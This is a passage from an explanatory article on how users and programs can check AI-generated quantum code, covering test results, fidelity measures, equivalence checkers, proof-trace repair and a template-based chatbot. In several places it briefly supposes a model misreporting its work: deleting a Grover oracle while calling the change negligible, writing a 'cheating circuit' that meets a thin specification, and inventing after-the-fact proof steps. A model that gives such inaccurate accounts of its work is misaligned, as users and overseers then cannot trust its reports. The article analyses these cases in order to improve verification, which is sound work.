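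Missing code is a further problem for any kind of highlighting. If the model leaves out `qc.x(3)`, there is no token to underline.

### Showing test results

Test results are probably more useful than highlights because they come from running the code, but people can trust them too much, too. Participants in the highlighting study could run unit tests whenever they liked. On one problem, eight of the 30 made a repair that would pass all the tests but fail in a case the tests didn't cover. This happened with and without highlights.

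Some evidence suggests that test results help reviewers more than written arguments do, but the reviewers in these experiments were language models. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a coding agent's repair had solved a problem. Unchecked, structured written evidence helped the models catch more faulty repairs, but also made them reject more good ones. With results from the official tests, five of the six models improved on both measures, and two judged all 122 repairs correctly.

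These results are a best case, because official tests aren't available when an agent repairs a new problem. People may also respond to test results differently than agents do.

An assistant could also make users think before it shows them anything. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to engage with the task first, although this took more effort. A quantum assistant could ask users which string they expect Qiskit to print and then run the circuit. Users who expect 110 and see 000 can tell that something is wrong without understanding phase kickback.

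### What nobody has tested with quantum programmers

No published study seems to have tested whether explanations help people catch errors in AI-generated quantum code. The four engineers who rated explanations for d'Aloisio and colleagues judged the text, not whether it helped them find a fault.

Other studies have examined how well people understand circuits or use visual tools. In *Validation of an analyzability model for quantum software* (2026), participants built circuits in a simulator and answered eight questions about each one's behaviour. *Visualization enhances Problem Solving in multi-Qubit Systems* (2025) used eye tracking and analysed results from 31 people fairly new to quantum physics. In *QuantumEyes* (2023), twelve experts tried a tool for following a circuit's state, and in *Quantivine* (2023), ten researchers used another tool for circuits of 30 to 99 qubits. These tools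 might make an explanation easier to check, but the studies didn't test this on a model's mistakes.

Gao and colleagues suggest a suitable design for studying code review, in which researchers vary the level of explanation and whether the AI is right. For quantum code, some participants could see only the circuit, others a fluent explanation, and others an explanation with a test to run. Half of the circuits would contain a fault. The researchers would have to count the working circuits that participants rejected as well as the faults they caught, because someone who rejects every circuit will catch every fault.

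Finding enough participants would be hard. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of faults caught takes about 170 judgements of faulty circuits in each group. If each person judged five faulty circuits, three groups would need roughly 100 people, and probably more because one person's judgements tend to be alike. The survey of quantum developers received 38 completed responses, despite starting with a list of 1,397 people in companies and government agencies and also approaching universities. Students on a quantum computing course would be easier to recruit, and may also be the most likely to trust a fluent explanation.

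## Can a program check the explanation?

People overlook many errors in generated code even when they have an explanation, so it would help to have a program check the explanation. A program can check only claims with an exact meaning, which rules out claims like "The circuit makes clever use of interference." To check "H and X can be swapped," a program can compute what the circuit does with the gates in each order and compare the results.

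### The order of H and X

Suppose a model moves an X gate in a circuit from before an H gate to after it, and explains that the order makes no difference. The user runs each order a thousand times on a qubit that starts as |0⟩. Both orders give 0 and 1 about equally often, so the explanation seems to hold.

It is false. With H first, the qubit enters the plus state, which X leaves unchanged. With X first, the qubit becomes |1⟩, and H turns that into the minus state. The two results differ by a relative phase, which this measurement can't detect.

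A program can find the difference by multiplying matrices. The first column of a gate's matrix gives its output for |0⟩, and the second gives its output for |1⟩. With a semicolon between the rows, the gates are

H = (1/√2) [1 1; 1 −1]

X = [0 1; 1 0]

In a product, the gate on the right acts first, so the two orders are

H first: U = XH = (1/√2) [1 −1; 1 1]

X first: V = HX = (1/√2) [1 1; −1 1]

The first columns are the plus state and the minus state. The entries in the second columns are also equal in size, so starting from |1⟩ would give the same even split and also reveal nothing.

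Process fidelity measures how close two operations are:

F = |Tr(U†V)|² / d²

Here U† is the inverse of U, Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal, and d is the number of amplitudes, which is 2 for one qubit. If U and V do the same thing, U†V is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Its trace is d, so F is 1. A global phase makes no difference, because the formula uses only the size of the trace. For H and X,

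U†V = ½ [1 1; −1 1] [1 1; −1 1] = [0 1; −1 0]

Both diagonal entries are 0, so F is 0, the lowest possible score, even though the two circuits give identical measurement results. A correct explanation would be that X turns into Z when it moves past H, since HX = ZH. A program could confirm this by multiplying the matrices.

Process fidelity can also mislead, because it covers every possible input, which may be more than the user needs. Guo and colleagues give two ways to prepare a four-qubit GHZ state, the equal superposition of 0000 and 1111. One applies CNOTs in a chain, from q0 to q1, q1 to q2 and q2 to q3. The other is the same except that the second CNOT runs from q0 to q2. Both work if every qubit starts as 0, but they behave differently whenever q1 starts as 1. That is half of all inputs, so their process fidelity is (8/16)², or 0.25. In the QuanBench results, DeepSeek R1's programs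 had an average process fidelity of 49% when they passed the tests and 51% when they failed, so a low score there is weak evidence of a wrong program.

A high fidelity score can also mislead. In a Grover search over 12 qubits with one marked string, the oracle changes the sign of one amplitude out of 4,096. The process fidelity between that oracle and an empty circuit is (4,094/4,096)², or about 0.999. If a model deleted the oracle and described the change as negligible, the score could be used to support that description, even though the search would no longer work.

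### Simulation

The matrix for n qubits has 4ⁿ entries, which is about 17 million for 12 qubits and a trillion for 20, so practical checkers avoid writing it out when they can.

The simplest alternative is to simulate both circuits from the same input and compare the final states. Each run gives one column of the matrix. Burgholzer and Wille (2020) argue in *Advanced Equivalence Checking for Quantum Circuits* that a few runs reveal more about a quantum circuit than about an ordinary logic circuit. An AND gate with one input at 0 always outputs 0, which masks any error in the other input. Quantum gates are reversible and don't mask errors this way, so a small error often spreads through most of the matrix. In one of their examples, leaving out the last of 16 gates changed all eight columns, so a run from any starting string would have exposed the error.

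If the runs agree, however, this only suggests that the circuits are equivalent. Some differences don't show up from any starting string. For example, a Z gate adds at most a global phase to a qubit that starts as |0⟩ or |1⟩, so the result matches that of an empty circuit. Only an input in superposition reveals the difference. *Context-Verified, Error-Budget-Aware Decomposition Selection for Toffoli Networks* (2026), which describes a tool for rewriting circuits, reports that a weak state-by-state check let wrong circuits through.

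### Stabilizer reasoning

For some circuits, a program can follow a few simple operations instead of the amplitudes. The state |0⟩ is the one that Z leaves unchanged, and the plus state is the one that X leaves unchanged. X multiplies the minus state by −1, so −X leaves that state unchanged. A stabilizer checker describes states in this way and updates the description after each gate. To compare two circuits on one qubit, it only has to find out what becomes of Z and X:

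| Before the circuit | After H, then X | After X, then H |
|---|---|---|
| Z | X | −X |
| X | −Z | Z |

The first row means that a qubit in |0⟩ ends in the plus state with one gate order and in the minus state with the other. Both rows differ in sign between the two orders, so the program doesn't need to calculate any amplitudes to reject the claim that the gates can be swapped.

For n qubits, the checker must follow 2n such operations, which is manageable even for thousands of qubits. But the method is efficient only for Clifford gates, which include H, S, X, Z and CNOT. The Bernstein-Vazirani circuit uses only Clifford gates, so a stabilizer checker could verify a very large version of it. The T gate, which multiplies |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4), is not a Clifford gate. It can turn one operation into a sum of two, so the work may double with every T gate. *Efficient equivalence checking of Clifford-U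 circuits with shared single-qubit unitaries* (2026) extends fast checking to a restricted class of non-Clifford circuits, but most useful algorithms still need a more general method.

### ZX-calculus and QCEC

The ZX-calculus represents a circuit as a diagram of nodes joined by wires, with rules for replacing one piece of the diagram with another. To compare two circuits, a program joins one to the inverse of the other and simplifies the result. If only bare wires remain, the circuits cancel out and are therefore equivalent. The list of rules the program applied is then a proof certificate, as Peham, Burgholzer and Wille (2022) point out in *Equivalence Checking of Quantum Circuits with the ZX-Calculus*.

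If some nodes remain, the result is inconclusive. Peham and colleagues show that the simplification always succeeds for equivalent Clifford circuits but can fail for others. They found a fairly small example with two equivalent circuits for a gate that flips its target only when three control qubits are all 1. One circuit used an extra helper qubit and the other didn't, and the program couldn't reduce them to bare wires. A model's correct explanation could therefore fail this check.

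Another approach uses decision diagrams, which store a matrix as a graph and keep only one copy of each repeated block. The identity matrix is so repetitive that it needs only one node per qubit. Burgholzer and Wille therefore start from the identity, then add gates from one circuit on one side and inverted gates from the other circuit on the other side. If the circuits are equivalent and the program moves through them at matching rates, the graph stays small. In principle this method can determine whether any two circuits are equivalent, but in the worst case the graph grows exponentially.

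QCEC, a free tool from the Munich Quantum Toolkit, runs decision diagrams, the ZX-calculus and simulation in parallel. Measurements by Peham and colleagues show why it helps to have more than one method. The table shows how long each method took to prove that a compiled circuit matched its original, with a limit of one hour.

| Circuit | Qubits | ZX-calculus | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
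| GHZ state | 65 | 0.06 s | under 0.01 s |
| Fourier transform | 38 | 0.32 s | over 1 hour |
| Grover's search | 8 | 12.15 s | 0.91 s |
| Quantum random walk | 9 | over 1 hour | 1.31 s |

The number of qubits is a poor guide to how long a check will take. Decision diagrams did well on circuits with a lot of repeated structure and badly on those with many small rotation angles. Rounding errors in the angles make blocks that should be identical differ slightly, so the program has to store them separately. Newer tools also do well on different circuits. In the tests reported in *Equivalence Checking of Quantum Circuits via Path-Sum and Weighted Model Counting* (2026), QuPRS did best on the Fourier transform, Quokka# on GHZ states and QCEC on Grover's search.

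Rounding can also make a checker wrong. *Equivalence Checking of Quantum Circuits by Model Counting* (2024) found that QCEC, a ZX-calculus program, gave wrong results for many circuits with a planted phase error. QCEC rounds angles to allow for harmless inaccuracies, so it can also accept two slightly different circuits as equivalent. Whether a circuit counts as "verified" therefore depends on the tool and its settings.

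A model often writes a Python function that builds a circuit of any size, but QCEC can compare only one size at a time. Checking the function for 3, 4 and 5 qubits leaves the 6-qubit case unchecked. *Parameterized equivalence checking of quantum circuit generators via weighted automata* (2026) presents a method that can cover every size at once. On the pairs where both tools found a difference, QCEC's median time was almost six times that of the new method.

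### How hard is the general problem?

In *"Identity check" is QMA-complete*, Janzing, Wocjan and Beth (2003) begin with someone who claims that a different sequence of gates does the same job as a given one, but doesn't say why. They ask how hard it is to find out whether the claim is true. A user with an unexplained circuit is in much the same situation.

Janzing and colleagues study a version of the problem that allows for small errors. The two circuits are guaranteed either to nearly agree on all inputs, up to one global phase, or to differ noticeably on at least one, and the checker must decide which. They prove that this problem is QMA-complete. QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, contains the problems for which a quantum computer can efficiently confirm a "yes" answer when given the right quantum state as evidence. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the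 class, so a method that settled all cases quickly could be used to solve every problem in QMA quickly. Few experts expect such a method to exist, even for quantum computers.

In the proof, "yes" means that the circuits differ, and the evidence consists of states that reveal the difference. Nobody knows of similarly compact evidence that works for every pair of equivalent circuits. Simplifying the problem doesn't help much. *Non-Identity Check Remains QMA-Complete for Short Circuits* (2009) shows that the problem is just as hard when the circuits are short. According to *Two QCMA-complete problems*, even checking only whether a circuit returns every bit string unchanged, ignoring phases, is complete for QCMA, a related class in which the evidence is an ordinary string of bits.

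These results are for the worst case, and many real circuits are much easier to check. In the tests for *Context-Verified, Error-Budget-Aware Decomposition Selection for Toffoli Networks*, QCEC certified 19 circuits in a median of 0.02 seconds per circuit, though a 22-qubit adder took about 50 seconds.

An explanation can make the check easier by showing why the two circuits are equivalent, for example by listing the small changes that turn one into the other. Checking a change that involves three qubits takes only 8 × 8 matrices, however large the rest of the circuit is. A program could then check a hundred such changes in a circuit too large to compare as a whole. The model still has to find the changes, and for some equivalent pairs there is presumably no short list.

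### Repairs with a proof trace

Li and colleagues built a system on this idea. It repairs faulty quantum circuits and accepts a repair only if it comes with a list of steps that other programs have checked, called a proof trace. The system works in four stages:

1. A language model proposes several repairs. For each one it also writes a structured rationale, which gives the type of each change, the part of the circuit it affects and the reason it is valid.
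2. An ordinary program compiles the rationale into a proof trace by matching each step to a rule from a fixed list. If a step doesn't fit any rule, the system discards the repair.
3. Verifiers check the steps with equivalence checking, the ZX-calculus, stabilizer reasoning or simulation. One failed step is enough to reject the whole trace. The repaired circuit must also meet a specification of what it should do.
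4. From the repairs that are left, the system picks one that changes little and has a short trace.

The language model never judges its own work, and a false reason does no harm if a verifier catches it.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 500 circuits with 2 to 130 qubits from QASMBench, a public collection. They made 5,000 faulty versions, ten of each circuit, by deleting, inserting or reordering gates, changing an angle or switching qubits. They used GPT-4o-mini, a language model that is now well out of date, and compared proof traces with two simpler set-ups. In one, the same model repaired the circuit with a free-text explanation, and in the other it did so with no explanation.

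| | No explanation | Free text | Proof trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty circuits repaired | 75.3% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| Accepted repairs that were right | 65.9% | 66.7% | 96.1% |
| Explanations that passed verification | – | 18.6% | 94.8% |
| Average time per repair | 9.8 s | 11.1 s | 21.3 s |

The second row, which Li and colleagues call semantic precision, matters most to a user. About one in three repairs from the simpler set-ups was wrong, compared with one in 25 from the full system. HornBro, an earlier repair tool, reached 82.3% and took 38.2 seconds. The differences in the first row are small and could be due to chance, which is unsurprising because checking a repair doesn't make the model better at finding one.

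Li and colleagues found that removing any one verifier lowered the share of explanations that passed. The share fell from 94.8% to 81.5% without the ZX-calculus, to 84.2% without stabilizer reasoning, and to 86.9% without simulation. Repair success also fell, to between 71.7% and 74.9%.

The system repaired more than 78% of the faulty circuits with up to 14 qubits. As circuits grew larger, success declined gradually and verification began to take most of the time. More than 88% of explanations still passed for circuits with over 65 qubits. Changed angles and switched qubits were the hardest faults to repair, but over 92% of the accepted repairs for these faults were correct. Stronger language models found more repairs, and precision stayed high with all the models tested.

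### What did the verifiers accept?

Li and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it is verified, whether or not it reflects how the model found the repair. GPT-4o-mini could recognise a familiar circuit, write it out from memory and then invent valid steps that lead to it, and the trace would still pass verification.

They answer this objection in advance. They write that they aim to explain the artefact, not the model, and that their approach is complementary to research on the model's reasoning. This aim is reasonable, but it means that the 94.8% figure can't be compared with the disclosure rates from hint tests, although both are called faithfulness.

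The 94.8% figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of verification. The system accepts a repair only if its whole trace passes, so the rate among accepted repairs should be 100%. The figure must therefore refer to a larger group, perhaps all traces that compiled, but the paper doesn't specify which. If that group excludes rationales that failed to compile, the figure overstates how often the model's explanations are correct.

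The 18.6% for free text is even less clear. A verifier can't process a paragraph, so the text must have been converted into steps first, and the paper doesn't explain how. "The X gate puts the helper in the minus state" is true and useful for understanding the Bernstein-Vazirani circuit, but it isn't a transformation, so it would match no rule. Many of the free-text explanations may have failed because of their form, so the result doesn't show that more than 80% of them were false.

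The gain in precision is more convincing, though the experiment doesn't show that it came from the traces. The full system also checks the repaired circuit against a specification, and the simpler set-ups apparently did not. A fairer comparison would give the free-text version the same final check but no trace. Li and colleagues removed individual verifiers but did not run this comparison.

The same verifiers both selected and scored the repairs, so an error in a verifier could let a bad repair through and then count it as correct. This is a particular concern for the largest circuits, because the system only estimates fidelity when an exact check is too hard.

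### The step that fixes the bug

Many of the rules used in the traces preserve equivalence, which means that the circuit does the same thing before and after the step. If every step in a trace were of this kind, the repaired circuit would have the same fault as the original. At least one step therefore has to change what the circuit does, and no equivalence checker can approve that step by comparing the circuits before and after it.

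In the paper's own example, someone has switched two gates whose order matters. The free-text explanation wrongly describes the gates as equivalent in either order. The proof trace has three steps: a local rewrite checked with the ZX-calculus, the cancellation of two consecutive X gates, and a tidied rotation angle. As labelled, all three preserve what the circuit does, apart from small numerical differences. None of them restores the correct gate order, so the trace can't be a full account of the repair.

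Some of the 5,000 cases may avoid the difficulty. One way of making a faulty version was to insert gates, and these could include gates with no overall effect, such as two X gates in a row. Equivalence-preserving steps can remove those gates, but a circuit with only such gates added was already correct. The paper doesn't report how many cases were like this.

Consider the Bernstein-Vazirani circuit without `qc.x(3)`. A useful trace could begin like this:

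- Step 1 inserts X on q3. This changes what the circuit does.
- The reason is that the specification requires a minus sign for every string x in which exactly one of q1 and q2 is 1. Without the X gate, no string gets a minus sign.
- A verifier compares the signs before and after the step with the specification.

An equivalence checker can verify any later steps that only shorten the circuit. The first step, the one a user wants explained, can be checked only against a statement of what the circuit should do.

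It isn't clear what that statement was in the experiments. Li and colleagues write that the repair system had no access to the original circuit, which they used only for scoring, so the system must have used some other specification to accept or reject repairs. If it was a set of tests, they may have missed some errors, which could explain why 3.9% of the accepted repairs were wrong.

Proof traces suit compilation and optimisation better. In these tasks, the user starts with a circuit that is supposed to be right and wants a shorter one that does the same thing. The starting circuit is the specification, and every step should preserve equivalence to it.

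### Leaving the physics to ordinary software

Another option is to use language models only to interpret the user's request. C4Q 2.0, a chatbot described in *Architecture for a Trustworthy Quantum Chatbot* (2025), uses one small language model to sort each request into one of five types and another to pick out details such as an angle. A rule-based engine then does the quantum calculations with Qiskit, and the code and its comments come from templates that people wrote.

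If a user asks what a Hadamard gate does to |1⟩, the engine calculates the minus state, so the physics doesn't have to come from the language models. A developer can also find out fairly easily from the system's records why the chatbot gave a particular answer, because the request type and the extracted details determine which template it fills in and how. No general-purpose model offers a comparable explanation of its choices.

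C4Q's developers used their own questions to compare it with three general chatbots. With recent versions of Qiskit, C4Q's answers were correct and complete 97.9% of the time, compared with 25.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 13.5% for DeepSeek-R1. With older versions, o1 scored 61.5%, so outdated code caused much of the gap. The comparison favors C4Q because it covered the kinds of question C4Q was built to answer. The other chatbots are also long out of date.

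C4Q can still misread a request. The model that extracts details matched the expected answer about 88% of the time overall, but it got the phase shift wrong in almost 30% of cases, often by confusing it with the qubit's initial state. The engine would then give a correct answer to a different question from the one the user asked. To prevent this, C4Q shows users its interpretation and asks them to confirm or correct it.

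In exchange for this reliability, C4Q handles only a very narrow range of requests. It can define, draw and apply a fixed set of gates and solve two optimisation problems, the travelling salesperson and the knapsack. A request for a Bernstein-Vazirani circuit fits none of these five types. To add the two optimisation problems, the developers had to write training examples and templates and retrain both language models for about nine hours each on a laptop.

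### What no checker can settle

C4Q asks for confirmation because no calculation can establish what the user meant, and this limit applies to every checker described here. Suppose a user asks for the hidden string 011 without giving the bit order. One model puts q0 first and another puts it last, and each writes a specification to match. A checker can prove that each circuit meets its specification, although only one circuit is what the user wanted. The case for the code's correctness therefore also depends on the translation from English into a specification, which only the user can approve.

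Similarly, a checker can confirm that the Bernstein-Vazirani circuits with and without a helper qubit find the same string, provided that it fixes the helper's starting state, but it can't choose between the two designs for the user. An explanation that the model's code keeps the helper "for flexibility" gives the checker no equation to test.

An incomplete specification causes more trouble than a missing one, because a useless program can be proved to meet it. If the specification requires only that the program print 110, a valid proof would show that the cheating circuit described earlier meets it, even though that circuit never queries the function.

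Even the verdict on H and X depends on the specification. A user who wants a random bit can apply the gates in either order and measure the qubit. If the circuit applies another H before the measurement, one order always gives 0 and the other always gives 1. The matrices of the two gates are the same in both cases, so a program can't distinguish the cases without a specification of what the circuit is for.
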